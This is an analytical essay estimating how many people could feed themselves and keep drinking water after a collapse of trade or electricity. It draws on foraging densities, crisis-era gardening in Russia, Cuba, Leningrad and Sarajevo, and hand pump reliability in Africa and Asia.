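Foragers need a lot of land because people can eat only a small part of what grows wild. *Sustainable human population density in Western Europe* compared 215 hunter-gatherer groups and found that population density is higher where plants grow faster. By its equations, doubling plant growth multiplies population density by about 3.6 for groups that live mainly by gathering, but by only 1.9 for hunters. Hunters gain less, probably because much of the extra growth is wood and leaves that game animals cannot eat.

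The next table applies three densities to the world's roughly 130 million square kilometres of ice-free land.

| Basis | People per square kilometre | World total |
|---|---|---|
| World population just before farming | 0.03 | 4 million |
| Hadza country today | 0.25 | 33 million |
| Modelled maximum for Ice Age Australia and New Guinea | 0.56 | 73 million |

The 4 million figure is an extrapolation in *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution*. The Hadza density overstates what foraging alone can support, since most Hadza now eat farmed food. The highest density comes from *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul*, whose result is well above earlier estimates for the same region. Even 73 million is less than 1 percent of the people alive today, and about ten million is a more likely limit. The land now has less wild food than it did before farming, because fields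 and pastures cover much of the best land and large game is scarce. Researchers estimated in 2023 that the world's wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes in total. If half of that is edible and provides 1,500 kilocalories a kilogram, it would feed humanity for less than a day.

People leaving a city to forage would run out of land almost at once. At the Hadza's population density, a million people would need four million square kilometres, an area larger than India, and most land with plenty of wild food already belongs to someone. The newcomers would also lack the skills. Marlowe (2005) points out that recent foragers depend on complex technology suited to where they live, such as harpoons and kayaks for walrus, weirs for salmon, and blowguns or nets for forest game. BaYaka children start foraging on their own at about five, after years of accompanying adults. A newcomer would have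 to learn which plants are poisonous and how to make a working bow while already hungry.

Wild greens, nuts and shellfish could still add to a diet, but farming poor soil would feed far more people. The yield assumed for the invented Malawian family, without fertilizer or new seed, was 900 kilograms of maize per hectare. At that yield, a square kilometre planted entirely with maize would supply enough energy for about 420 people, nearly 1,700 times the Hadza population density.

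## Household plots and city gardens in past collapses and wars

Foraging could not feed a city, but gardening might help. When food supplies failed in the past, townspeople dug up lawns, parks and suburban fields to grow food, and some writers credit these plots with feeding whole countries. The amount of food the plots could supply depended mainly on how much land each family had.

### How much a potato plot yields

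In cool climates people often plant potatoes, which give more energy per square metre than grain and don't need milling. Farms worldwide average about 2.2 kilograms per square metre, mostly with fertilizer. Suppose a garden without fertilizer or manure yields 1.2. The gardener keeps 0.2 kilograms as seed for the next year, and 15 percent of the rest rots or sprouts in storage. At 770 kilocalories per kilogram:

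energy per square metre: (1.2 − 0.2) × 0.85 × 770 ≈ 655 kilocalories

area per person: 2,100 × 365 ÷ 655 ≈ 1,170 square metres

Plenty of manure might raise the yield to 2 kilograms and cut the area needed to about 650 square metres. A yield of 0.8 kilograms would increase the area to almost 2,000 square metres. At 1.2 kilograms, a family of three needs about 3,500 square metres, or half a football pitch. One person with a hoe could dig that in about three weeks, or longer if it was lawn.

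Finding seed would be harder for a beginner. Planting 1,170 square metres takes about 234 kilograms of seed potatoes, enough to feed one person for almost three months. Gardeners can use less seed by planting pieces or thick peelings with buds, though small pieces usually yield less.

Potatoes take three to four months to grow. If supplies failed in April, a family with seed potatoes ready could eat its own crop by August. If supplies failed in October, a family in northern Europe would have to wait until spring to plant, so its main harvest would be about ten months away.

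### Russia and Armenia in the 1990s

Many Russians already had plots when the Soviet economy collapsed. The government had given city people land during the Second World War and again at the end of the 1980s, and factories rented fields where their workers could grow potatoes. In November 1990, Leningrad rationed meat, eggs, butter and flour but left people to find their own potatoes and vegetables, according to the Irish Farmers Journal article *Survival rations and farming survivors in Russia*. The article gives the size of a typical dacha plot, a garden outside the city, as about 200 square metres, but the standard Soviet allotment was 600. If planted entirely with unfertilized potatoes, 600 square metres would feed one person for about half the year.

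The Los Angeles Times article *Russia Copes With Crisis in Agriculture* reports a Russian researcher's estimate that dacha gardeners grew 91 percent of the country's potatoes and 77 percent of its vegetables. If Russians ate 120 kilograms of potatoes and 80 kilograms of vegetables a year, roughly the average at the time, the gardeners supplied about 270 kilocalories per person per day, an eighth of what a person needs. Most of the rest came from bread and other foods that gardeners did not produce.

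Household plots also produced more than half of Russia's food by value, up from a quarter in 1990. Clarke, Varshavskaya and colleagues (2000), in *The Myth of the Urban Peasant*, explain that their share grew mostly because the large farms were failing. Household output rose by 17 percent from 1990 to 1992 and then stopped growing, while output on the large farms fell by well over half. For example, if household output rose from 25 units to 29 while large-farm output fell from 75 to 29, households would produce half the total.

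The official figures combine city gardens with village plots, whose owners kept cows and pigs. *Working Land in Russia* (2006) questions whether households could have grown all their animals' feed on 2 percent of the country's cropland, as Soviet statistics implied. Clarke and colleagues say that collective farms supplied the fodder. A family's milk could therefore depend on feed that collective farms grew with tractors.

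#### Did the plots feed the poor?

Clarke and colleagues surveyed households in four Russian cities. Just over half had a plot, but only 18 percent grew all their own potatoes and vegetables, and hardly any produced their own meat or milk. The households with the lowest incomes were the least likely to grow their own, while owning a car or motorcycle roughly doubled the chance. The average household with a plot spent 860 hours a year working it and saved about 6 percent of its food budget. Clarke and colleagues conclude that gardening was mainly a leisure activity of better-off families.

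Researchers who studied the countryside reached the opposite conclusion. *Household Income and the Role of Household Plots in Rural Russia* (2006) found that plots were essential to the subsistence of poor families. *The Role of Household Plots in Rural Areas*, based on surveys in three regions in 1995, says their importance can hardly be exaggerated. Both conclusions can be right because the researchers studied different people. Official budget surveys for 1998 show that rural families grew 40 percent of their food by value, urban families 8 percent, and families in Moscow and St Petersburg almost none.

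Money saved is also a poor measure of a plot's value in an emergency. Potatoes were cheap in the 1990s because farmers and traders still supplied them. Clarke and colleagues suggest that city people kept gardening in places where they remembered empty shops, and gardening was most common in two cities with harsh climates and weak food markets. If the shops had emptied again, these families would have had a crop in the ground, but few had enough land to feed themselves. Even the median Russian farm, at a tenth of a hectare, could not grow enough unfertilized potatoes to feed one person.

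Armenia had worse power cuts than Russia. In the winters from 1992 to 1995, most homes had electricity for only an hour or two a day. The government had just broken up the collective farms and given more than 300,000 families an average of over a hectare each. These families grew much of the country's food, but Armenia still needed imported wheat and food aid. With that much land, they were small farmers rather than gardeners, and many had worked on the collective farms.

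### Cuba after 1990

Cuba lost most of its foreign trade when the Soviet Union and its allies stopped buying its sugar at high prices and selling it cheap oil. It had imported about half its calories, as well as the fertilizer, fuel and tractor parts for its own farms. Between 1988 and 1994, vegetable production fell by 65 percent, beans by 77 percent, and roots and tubers by 42 percent, according to *The Paradox of Cuban Agriculture* (2012). *Who Will Feed Cuba?* (Spoor and Thiemann, 2016) shows that sugar cane yields fell from 58 tonnes per hectare in 1990 to 29 in 1995.

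In most accounts, the average Cuban's food supply fell to 1,863 kilocalories a day, from 2,899 according to *Impact of Energy Intake, Physical Activity, and Population-wide Weight Loss* or 3,100 according to *Beyond the “special period”* (2019). A later study, summarized by NEJM Clinician, gives 2,400 kilocalories for the crisis years and an average weight loss of 5.5 kilograms. People who ate 1,000 kilocalories a day less for years would normally lose far more weight than that, so the 1,863 figure probably describes the worst year and misses some food that people grew, bartered or bought illegally. Even so, poor diets caused an epidemic of nerve damage that harmed people's sight (*Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances*).

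Cuban farmers replaced many of their tractors with oxen, and the number of working oxen more than doubled during the 1990s. They could do this within a few years because Cuba had 4.8 million cattle in 1990, almost one for every two people, and farmers could train the young males. Milk production still fell by 38 percent by 1995.

#### What the city gardens supplied

Between 1993 and 1998, the Cuban government lent small plots of unused land in and around cities to 142,862 people. *The Paradox of Cuban Agriculture* counts 383,000 urban farms on 50,000 hectares by about 2010, an average of 1,300 square metres each. They produced 1.5 million tonnes of vegetables a year and supplied at least 70 percent of the fresh vegetables in Havana. The average yield was 3 kilograms per square metre, and the best gardens reached 20.

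At 250 kilocalories per kilogram, a typical value for mixed vegetables, the whole harvest gave each of Cuba's 11.2 million people:

1.5 billion kg × 250 ÷ (11.2 million × 365) ≈ 92 kilocalories a day

That is about 4 percent of what a person needs. The gardens did far more for Cubans' vitamins than for their calories.

*Beyond the “special period”* cites estimates that Cuba imported 50 percent of its calories in the 1980s, 44 percent in 1994 and 50 percent again in 2014. By the official figures, imports supplied about 820 of the 1,863 kilocalories per person per day in 1994. Food from Cuba's own farms had fallen from about 1,550 kilocalories to 1,040, so local growers did not make up for the lost imports in the worst years.

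Supporters and critics of Cuban farming have quoted very different figures for the share of food that Cuba imports. The critic Dennis Avery cited 84 percent as proof that the organic success was a lie. *The Paradox of Cuban Agriculture* replies that this figure covers only rationed food, and it puts total import dependence in 2003 at 16 percent. The 16 percent figure comes from FAO trade balances, which record tonnes, so a tonne of watery vegetables probably counts as much as a tonne of wheat. The estimates of 40 to 50 percent are more useful here because they measure calories.

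Vegetable production recovered after 1994, and by 2007 it was 145 percent above its 1988 level, with 72 percent fewer agricultural chemicals. But imports of wheat, rice, beans and meat also grew.

#### Cuba in 2026

A US oil blockade has again left Cuba with almost no fuel for its power stations (López, 2026, *How Cubans are navigating the US oil blockade with rechargeable fans*). Farmers near Havana have gone back to oxen and replaced more profitable crops with cassava (AFP, 2026, *Del tractor al buey*). An ear of maize that costs 30 pesos at the farm sells for 200 to 250 in Havana, mostly because of transport (Gomez, 2026, *Widespread Hunger in Cuba*). Officials are again asking families in Guantánamo to plant their yards (Ortiz, 2026, *Families in Guantánamo Urged to Grow Their Own Food Amid Escalating Crisis*).

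In November, ABC News' *Charity-run kitchens in Havana feed a growing number of Cubans* (2026) described hundreds of people queuing each night for what might be their only meal of the day. Cuba has had more than thirty years to develop its city gardens, probably with more government support than any other country has given. Yet many Cubans are going hungry, even though the country can still import some food.

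### Wartime gardens

#### Leningrad

German forces cut Leningrad off in September 1941, too late to plant anything. Starvation killed between 630,000 and 1 million of the city's 2.5 million people during the siege, according to estimates in *Why are there No Longer 'War Famines' in Contemporary Europe?* (Watson, 2002). Most of them died in the first winter. According to Russia's Presidential Library, the city ordered district officials in March 1942 to organize personal gardens, and it opened seed shops and offered growing advice. People planted parks and squares, mainly with vegetables because seed potatoes were scarce.

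Accounts put that year's harvest, including produce from farms run by factories, at about 77,000 to 136,000 tonnes. By summer, deaths and evacuations had reduced the population to roughly 800,000. Shared equally, the harvest would have given each person 65 to 120 kilocalories a day over the following year, plus vitamin C, which many people badly needed after a winter of scurvy. Flour and other staples came across Lake Ladoga by boat, and by truck over the ice in winter. These supplies and the much smaller population probably did more than the gardens to prevent a second winter like the first.

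#### Britain and the United States

Britain had about 800,000 allotments before the Second World War and 1.4 million by 1943, most of them around 250 square metres. Gardens and allotments grew over a million tonnes of food a year. Even if it had all been potatoes, a million tonnes would have given each of 48 million people about 44 kilocalories a day. Ships still brought Canadian wheat, and British farmers ploughed up pasture with more tractors and fertilizer than before the war.

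Americans planted about 20 million "victory gardens" in 1943. Officials credited them with roughly 40 percent of the country's fresh vegetables, or some 7.3 million tonnes. That works out to 365 kilograms per garden and 37 kilocalories a day per American. At a yield of 2 kilograms per square metre, each garden would need about 180 square metres. The gardens did not have to prevent a famine, because the United States had plenty of grain, but they freed farm labour, trucks and canned food for the war.

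#### Sarajevo

During the siege of Sarajevo from 1992 to 1995, people grew vegetables in parks, yards and balcony pots, but nobody measured the total harvest. In FAMA Collection's *Pick your lunch and catch your supper*, the pensioner Sulejman Begović recalls growing beans up a useless television aerial, in a garden he could reach only by risking his life.

Researchers estimated that 380,000 people in Sarajevo needed 240 tonnes of food a day when only 40 tonnes were arriving, according to Watson's *Supplying a City Under Siege* (University of Aberdeen). In the five months before the ceasefire of February 1994, deliveries met 84 percent of the estimated requirement. The famine that aid agencies predicted never came. Watson attributes this to people's good health before the war, the scale of the aid, and many other sources of food, including gardens, parcels from relatives and the black market.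 Watson also concludes that agencies overestimated how much aid people needed.

Body fat may have supplied more energy than the gardens. An adult who loses 10 kilograms in a year draws about 70,000 kilocalories from the body, or 190 a day. A 30-square-metre vegetable bed at the average Cuban yield supplies about 62 a day, which a whole family would share. FAMA Collection's *Dining table loaded with nothing* concludes that the city could not have survived without aid.

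#### Ukraine since 2022

Ukrainian households grew nearly all the country's potatoes before Russia's full-scale invasion, many of them on rural plots of a few tenths of a hectare. FAO's *Abstract of the household food security and agricultural livelihoods assessment* (2025) describes a survey of 2,874 households in nine frontline regions. Forty percent grew crops or kept animals, and 86 percent of those did so mainly to feed themselves.

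About 18 percent of the households that farmed were short of food, compared with 25 percent of the others. The plots probably caused part of this difference, but the survey cannot show how much, because older people were more likely to farm and many of them had pensions. Pensions were the main income of 42 percent of all households in these regions.

Growing food near the front in Ukraine has become harder. Thirty percent of crop growers reported smaller harvests, including 45 percent in the Kherson region, and 20 percent of livestock keepers had lost animals because of the war. They lacked seed, fertilizer and feed, and mines covered some of their land. UN News (2025) reports that FAO has given more than 250,000 rural families seed, feed, chicks, cash or vouchers. Ukraine grows far more grain than its people eat, so these families could usually still get bread.

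### How much room a modern city has

Boyd and Wilson (2025) give the best estimate for a whole city in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*. They studied Palmerston North, New Zealand, whose population of 91,800 is about the median for the world's cities. They used aerial images to measure the unpaved, treeless land in a sample of house lots, parks, school grounds and sports fields, and estimated that the whole city has 7.3 square kilometres of it, or 80 square metres per person.

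If people planted three-quarters of this land with peas, the most productive garden crop in Boyd and Wilson's analysis, they could feed 20.4 percent of the city. That is probably too optimistic, because the estimate of 292 square metres per person implies a yield of about 3.2 kilograms of shelled fresh peas per square metre, far more than most gardeners pick. Boyd and Wilson also assumed that electricity and piped water would continue. Crops can need 5 litres per square metre a day in dry weather. In besieged Sarajevo, the remaining water supply described in FAMA Collection's *The Siege Explainer* came to about 9 litres per person a day, not enough to water two square metres.

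At the unfertilized potato yield used above, planting the same three-quarters of the land would feed about 5 percent of Palmerston North's people, or all of them for 19 days a year. Most people in large cities have much less space. A city with 10,000 people per square kilometre has 100 square metres for each person, including roads and buildings. If it had the same share of open ground as Palmerston North, each person could plant 16 square metres, which would grow enough potatoes to feed them for five days.

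Boyd and Wilson propose growing most of the food on farmland at the city's edge, with machines that run on fuel made from local rapeseed. Under those conditions, one person needs only 156 square metres of potatoes. The next table shows how much land a city of ten million people would need at their figure and at the unfertilized one.

| Method | Land needed | Radius of a circle with that area |
|---|---|---|
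| Machines, fertilizer and high yields | 1,560 square kilometres | 22 kilometres |
| Hand tools and no fertilizer | 11,700 square kilometres | 61 kilometres |

Neither circle includes the land the city itself occupies, so the fields would extend further out. Even in the smaller one, many people could not walk to their plot and back in a day. In the larger one, they would have to move to the countryside, and someone would have to haul potatoes into the city for those who stayed.

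### Conditions where gardens helped

| Case | Typical plot | Garden food per person per day | Staples from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, late 1990s | 200–600 m² in cities, often more in villages | About 270 kilocalories | Grain from large farms and imports |
| Cuba, about 2010 | 1,300 m² per urban farm | 92 kilocalories | Imported wheat and rice |
| Leningrad, 1942 | Small beds in parks and yards | 65–120 kilocalories | Flour across Lake Ladoga |
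| Britain, 1943 | 250 m² | Up to about 44 kilocalories | Home-grown and Canadian wheat |
| United States, 1943 | About 180 m² | 37 kilocalories | Home-grown wheat |

Gardens never supplied most of the calories in these cases, and staples kept arriving from farms or ships. Gardens were most useful as a supplement to bread rather than a replacement for it. Sri Lanka also imported rice after its fertilizer ban. A loss of infrastructure could stop grain from reaching cities everywhere at once.

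The Russian and Ukrainian gardeners also had a head start because they already had land, tools and seed potatoes. Experience helped too, as households with members from the countryside were more likely to grow their own potatoes in Clarke and colleagues' survey. Boyd and Wilson cite skilled gardeners who could feed a person from 113 square metres without fertilizer, about a tenth of the area assumed here for a beginner. They left that result out of their main estimate because it comes from a single report and most city people lack such skill.

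Beginners also need food until the first harvest. Cubans had government rations and some body fat to draw on while production recovered, and people in Sarajevo had aid. Leningraders had very little food in the winter of 1941, and hundreds of thousands died before anyone could plant.

These cases probably make gardening look more effective than it usually is, because writers look for gardens in places where people survived. Watson describes two other cases where gardens could do almost nothing. In the Warsaw Ghetto, German authorities confined up to 445,000 Jews to about 9 square kilometres, or 20 square metres each including the buildings, on an official ration of 184 kilocalories a day. Smuggled food kept many of them alive for a time. In the western Netherlands, the Germans blocked supplies from September 1944, after the growing season, and Amsterdam's daily ration fell to 450 kilocalories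 by January. Undernutrition killed 2,351 people in the city by July 1945, while country people a few miles away, near the stored harvest, got through the winter without much distress.

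## Rural drinking water without electricity

Many rural families would get their water as usual if the grid failed, because they carry it from a hand pump, a well or a spring. Others have taps that depend on an electric pump, and those taps would run dry once the storage tank was empty.

### How rural people get water

The WHO/UNICEF Joint Monitoring Programme's *Progress on household drinking water, sanitation and hygiene 2000–2024* (2025) has the newest figures, covering about 3.5 billion rural people, as defined by each country. In 2024, 49 percent of them had piped water. Another 41 percent used other "improved" sources, whose design helps keep dirt out: boreholes, protected wells and springs, rainwater, and bottled or trucked water. About 240 million people used unprotected wells and springs, and 95 million drank from rivers, ponds and other surface water.

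The Joint Monitoring Programme grades improved water sources by how far away they are, whether water is available when people need it, and whether it is contaminated. The grades don't show whether a source needs power. Piped water, for example, includes both taps fed by gravity from a mountain spring and taps fed by an electric pump.

| Published category | Works without power | Needs power or fuel |
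|---|---|---|
| Piped water | Gravity schemes from springs and hill streams | Schemes with an electric or diesel pump |
| Boreholes | Hand pumps | Motorised pumps |
| Protected wells and springs | Springs, and wells with a bucket or hand pump | Wells with a small electric pump |
| Rainwater | Nearly all | Almost none |
| Bottled and trucked water | None | All |
| Unprotected wells and springs, surface water | Nearly all | Very few |

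The official drinking water scale counts trucked water as improved and ranks unprotected wells near the bottom, although the wells would still work in a blackout and the trucks would stop when the fuel ran out. In Turkmenistan, the share of rural people who rely mainly on tanker trucks for water rose from 6 percent in 2000 to 56 percent in 2019.

### Who relies on hand pumps

Almost 200 million people in sub-Saharan Africa get their main drinking water from about 700,000 hand pumps, according to the Rural Water Supply Network's *Stop the rot* (2022). Reliance is heaviest in Malawi, South Sudan, Zimbabwe, Guinea and Burkina Faso, where 42 to 61 percent of people use hand pumps (Ask for Water, *Stop the Rot III*, 2022).

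Most of the world's hand pumps are in Asia. *Functionality of handpump water supplies* (Foster, Furey and colleagues, 2019) lists 5.7 million in India and cites a 2011 estimate of more than 400 million users there. The number of users may have fallen since then, because the share of rural people in central and southern Asia with piped water rose from 36 to 43 percent between 2015 and 2024. Some families with a new tap presumably still have the old pump nearby.

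These figures imply about 70 people per pump in India. For Africa, Foster and colleagues give 184 million rural users and 680,000 pumps, or about 270 people per pump. African pumps therefore get much heavier use, which probably wears them out faster.

### How a hand pump works

The two most common community pumps in Africa are the India Mark II and the Afridev. Both have a cylinder below the water level in the well and a riser pipe that carries water from the cylinder to the surface. A string of rods connects the handle to a piston inside the cylinder.

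When someone pushes the handle down, the rods pull the piston up. A valve in the piston closes, so the piston lifts the water above it. At the same time, a second valve at the foot of the cylinder opens and lets in water from the well. When the handle comes back up, the piston sinks, the foot valve closes, and water passes up through the open piston valve. Rubber seals stop water from leaking around the piston.

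The weight of the water limits how deep a handpump can reach. A piston 63.5 millimetres across carries a load of about 3.2 kilograms for each metre of lift, or 143 kilograms at 45 metres. A handle that multiplies the user's force by eight reduces this to about 18 kilograms, not counting the weight of the rods. Ordinary handpumps work down to roughly 45 or 50 metres, and extra-deep models to about 80.

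Many shallow pumps in Bangladesh and eastern India have the piston at the surface and draw water up by suction. They can lift it only 7 or 8 metres in practice, but their moving parts are easy to reach, so villagers can replace a worn seal without pulling up the pipe.

### Which parts wear out

Engineering for Change, an organisation that catalogues technology for poor communities, gives these lifespans for parts of the India Mark II:

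- chain and valves: 4 years
- piston seals and handle bearings: 5 years
- rods: 10 years
- riser pipes: 12 years

The aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières gives the same figures in its *MANUAL PUMP submersible (India Mark II) 15m*, except that it expects riser pipes to last only 2 years. One of the two riser pipe figures may be a misprint, but both are possible, because some groundwater corrodes galvanised iron. Ask for Water (2022) found this corrosion in more than 20 African countries. Villages there have had to replace parts after a few months to a couple of years, when the parts should have lasted eight to ten years.

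Engineering for Change says that local workshops can make all the parts above ground. Akvopedia's *India Mark 2 and 3* explains that the parts below ground require a quality of manufacturing that most African countries lack.

### How often pumps break

Foster and colleagues estimate that about 26 percent of hand pumps in sub-Saharan Africa are out of order at any time. Official figures are much lower for India (6 percent) and Bangladesh (9 percent), but India's ministry reported 11.8 percent in 2009, and the newer 6 percent figure probably misses many broken pumps.

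Villages repair most breakdowns eventually. *Longitudinal borehole functionality in 15 rural Ghanaian towns* followed 51 boreholes and found that 67 percent were working in all three years and only 6 percent were broken in all three.

*Connecting narratives and numbers* (MacAllister, Whaley and colleagues, 2026) examined 145 boreholes with hand pumps in Ethiopia, Malawi and Uganda. A third had not broken down in the past year. In Malawi, half of the pumps that needed repair were fixed within a month, compared with just over a third in the other two countries. The researchers deliberately included pumps in every condition, so these figures are not national averages. They found that the state of the pump and the groundwater largely determined whether a pump broke down, while money, demand and access to spare parts had more effect on how long it stayed broken.

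Fast handpump repairs can depend on industry for transport and tools as well as parts. *The Impact of Rapid Handpump Repairs on Diarrhea Morbidity in Children* describes a Kenyan project that gave mechanics motorbikes, tools and a stock of parts so that they could finish most jobs in one visit. In a UNICEF survey of rural water points, only 36 percent of the working ones had spare parts in store.

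### When spare parts stop

Take 100 African hand pumps, of which 74 work when the supply of parts ends. Suppose that every part lasts exactly as long as Engineering for Change expects, and that the parts now in use are of all ages. If L is the lifespan of a part, the share of pumps in which that part is still good after t years is 1 − t ÷ L. A pump needs all six kinds of part, so the share still running after one year is:

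0.75 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.92 ≈ 0.30

This would leave 22 of the 74 pumps running if nobody repaired anything, which is close to the third of pumps in the three-country study that had gone a year without a breakdown. The table also includes two cases in which villagers make parts or take them from elsewhere.

| Time after parts stop | No repairs | Villagers replace chains, bearings, valves and seals | They also replace rods |
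|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 22 | 61 | 68 |
| 3 years | Fewer than 1 | 39 | 56 |
| 10 years | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The second column is realistic for many places. A smith can make a chain, and people can cut seals from leather or old tyres, though these leak more than factory seals. The 26 pumps that were already broken would supply some usable parts. Real lifespans vary, so a few pumps would probably still run after ten years even without new rods. In corrosive water, riser pipes last two years, so every pump would stop by the third year unless villagers found plastic or steel pipe to replace them.

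If half the pumps were lost, people could share the rest, so fewer than half would lose their supply. The India Mark II manual by the aid organisation ACF gives 1 to 2 cubic metres an hour as the usual minimum yield. At 1 cubic metre an hour, a pump used for 12 hours a day could give 800 people 15 litres each. People would have to walk further and queue, and the extra use would wear out the remaining pumps sooner.

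The invented Malawian family with a hand pump on its borehole would have a roughly even chance of getting through the first year without a repair. In the Malawian part of the three-country study, 45 percent of pumps had not broken down in the past year.

### Solar pumps and village taps

Rural water supply is moving away from hand pumps. Uganda's policy is to shift to piped water, although about 67 percent of its rural people still rely on hand pumps, according to Ask for Water's *Returning home*. Worldwide, 793 million people gained piped water between 2015 and 2024, about 214 million of them in rural areas.

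A typical village scheme pumps water from a borehole into a raised tank, which feeds the taps by gravity. If 1,000 people each use 20 litres a day, a full 20,000-litre tank lasts one day after the power fails. A diesel pump can keep refilling the tank until the fuel runs out.

Solar panels remove the need for both grid and fuel. Lifting 20,000 litres by 50 metres takes:

20,000 kg × 9.8 × 50 m = 9.8 million joules ≈ 2.7 kilowatt-hours

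With losses in the pump and motor, the scheme needs about 7 kilowatt-hours, which four large panels can supply on a sunny day. It needs no battery because the tank stores water for the night.

The panels can last 25 years, but the electronic controller and the sealed motor in the borehole often fail much sooner, and no village workshop can make either. If each has a 10 percent chance of failing in any year, 81 percent of schemes would still be running after one year, 53 percent after three and 12 percent after ten. Mechanics could keep some schemes running longer by combining parts from several, if the parts matched.

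Motorised pumps also have a poor record during drought. *Comparative performance of rural water supplies during drought*, which monitored water sources in Ethiopia, found that hand pumps were working more often than any other type and motorised boreholes least often. The motorised boreholes worked more often during an intensive maintenance programme, but villages would lack that kind of maintenance without industry.

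Gravity-fed water schemes would do best because they have no pump, so villagers only have to clear the intake and mend leaks. They suit mountain areas such as Nepal, the Andes and the Ethiopian highlands, but flat country has few places to build them.

### What people could use instead

When a hand pump fails on a wide dug well, people can open the cover and lower a bucket. On a borehole, they would first have to pull out the riser pipe and rods, which is heavy work without lifting tackle, and then lower a narrow tube closed by a valve at the bottom. A tube 8 centimetres wide and a metre long holds 5 litres. If each lift took a minute and a half, 270 people could draw 7.5 litres each in about ten hours, enough for drinking and cooking but little washing.

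The next table compares fallbacks for a family of six that uses 90 litres a day, including 18 for drinking.

| Fallback | Daily work | Health cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open well, 10 metres deep | Nine lifts of 10 litres, plus carrying | Dirty buckets and runoff contaminate the water |
| Spring | Five trips with a 20-litre can | Low if villagers fence and cover the spring, otherwise similar to an open well |
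| River or pond | Five trips with a 20-litre can | Usually the highest, especially downstream of other villages |
| Boiling the drinking water | Gathering about 2.4 kg of extra firewood | Kills germs, but adds smoke and a risk of burns |
| Solar disinfection | Filling nine 2-litre bottles and laying them in the sun | Kills most germs in clear water, but works poorly in muddy water |

The firewood figure assumes that an open fire puts 15 percent of the wood's heat into the water. It comes to almost 900 kilograms a year, a heavy burden where trees are scarce. Solar disinfection needs no fuel. Water in clear plastic bottles needs about six hours of strong sun, or two days under heavy cloud, and the family has to replace badly scratched bottles.

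Fetching water may take longer than treating it. In half of Malawi's households, women and girls already spend over 30 minutes a day fetching water. If the nearest working source were half an hour's walk further away, five trips a day would add five hours of walking, so most families would fetch less water and wash less.

Open wells fail too. *Mapping water sources and access to drinking water in the Lake Chad region* reports that 31 percent of wells without pumps were out of use in three health districts in Cameroon, about the same share as for boreholes with hand pumps (28 percent). A dry well or a collapsed wall can be as hard to fix as a worn pump piston.

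### How much more diarrhoea?

Water from unprotected sources usually contains more germs than water from improved ones, but the difference in illness is smaller than the official categories suggest. Pooled trials indicate that moving from an unprotected source to a shared improved one prevents perhaps a tenth of children's diarrhoea. Treating water at home prevents roughly a third, although parents in many of these trials knew their water was being treated, which may have led them to report less illness.

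Suppose that 1,000 children who drink from hand pumps have 3,000 bouts of diarrhoea a year. By these estimates, they would have about 3,300 if their families switched to open wells, and 2,200 if the families also treated the water. Few families treat every cup, so the actual number would probably be between these two figures.

The difference is small partly because water from improved sources is often already contaminated. In rural sub-Saharan Africa, 70 percent of people use an improved source, but only 24 percent have one that is free from contamination. Water can also pick up germs at home. *WaSH CQI*, a study in northern Ghana, found that households with safe storage containers were less likely to have heavily contaminated drinking water.

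Averages understate the danger of epidemics. One infected person can contaminate a shared pond, and untreated cholera can kill within hours. The Joint Monitoring Programme notes that most cholera cases occur in countries with poor water supply and sanitation. If clinics ran out of intravenous fluids and antibiotics, deaths would rise faster than cases, though families could still treat many patients with clean water, sugar and salt.

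The 335 million rural people who already drink from unprotected sources would see the smallest change. They are used to the work of collecting water, and the adults have some immunity to local germs. Their risk of illness would still rise if many neighbours with broken pumps started using the same pond.

### How many people would keep their water

Nobody publishes the share of rural water that needs power, so the estimate below has to assume it. For the end of the first year, it assumes that 10 to 30 percent of piped supplies still work, along with 50 to 80 percent of other improved sources and all unprotected and surface sources.

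The range for other improved sources is based on the hand pump example, in which 30 percent of the working pumps keep working through the first year without repairs and 82 percent do with simple repairs. Including protected springs and rainwater would raise the share of sources still working, while including motorised boreholes and bottled water would lower it. The range for piped water is a guess at how many schemes run on gravity or solar power.

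| Region | Rural people (millions) | Piped | Other improved | Unprotected or surface | People whose water continues (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central and southern Asia | 1,310 | 43% | 54% | 3% | 450–770 |
| Eastern and south-eastern Asia | 870 | 59% | 34% | 7% | 260–450 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 700 | 23% | 47% | 30% | 390–520 |
| Europe and Northern America | 250 | 91% | 6% | 3% | 40–90 |
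| Northern Africa and western Asia | 210 | 75% | 20% | 5% | 50–90 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 120 | 80% | 14% | 6% | 25–50 |
| Oceania without Australia and New Zealand | 11 | 19% | 41% | 40% | 7–9 |
| World | 3,470 | 49% | 41% | 10% | 1,200–2,000 |

Without electricity, between 56 and 75 percent of rural people in sub-Saharan Africa would keep their current water supply, compared with 15 to 35 percent in Europe and Northern America. The number of people who would keep theirs is least certain in southern Asia, because it depends on how many of the region's boreholes have electric pumps. In south-eastern Asia, the low end of the estimate is more likely where bottled water has replaced wells, as in Thailand, where more than 80 percent of people use bottled water.

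If villages could not make or salvage parts, the low end of the estimate would fall after the first year. Lowering the working share of other improved sources from 50 to 30 percent would reduce it by another 280 million people. New wells could offset some of this loss, since a few people with picks, buckets and rope can dig to shallow groundwater in a week or two of dry weather.

The remaining 1.5 to 2.3 billion rural people would need another source. In wet regions, most could carry water from a river, pond or neighbour's well and treat it at home. In dry districts where people and herds share deep motorised boreholes, there may be no other water within a day's walk.

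## How many could survive and where deaths would fall

A family with a working well can still starve, and a family with a full granary can still run out of water. An estimate of how many people could go on feeding themselves therefore has to combine the counts of farms, harvests and water supplies. For each group, the formula is:

people who keep feeding themselves = people in the group × share producing enough now × share of those still producing enough after yields fall × share of those with water

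Adding up the groups and subtracting anyone counted twice gives the total.

The effect of falling yields is larger than it looks, because many families have little to spare. If yields fall by 26 percent, the average for Africa in the yield model, a household that needs 2,500 kilocalories a day per adult man has to produce this much today:

2,500 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 3,380 kilocalories

With a 32 percent fall, which is the average for Asia, the figure is about 3,680. The hypothetical Malawian family produces 2,630, so it would fail either test.

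No survey reports how many households produce more than 3,380 kilocalories, so this estimate assumes that output follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that often fits incomes, with about two-thirds of households producing between 0.45 and 2.2 times the median. If 40 percent of African farm households reach 2,500 kilocalories now, about 26 percent would reach 3,380, so roughly two-thirds of the families who have enough today would still have enough.

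| Group (middle estimate) | People (millions) | Produce enough now | Still do after yields fall | Have water | Keep feeding themselves (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small farms, sub-Saharan Africa | 413 | 40% | 66% | 80% | 87 |
| Small farms, India | 644 | 50% | 63% | 80% | 162 |
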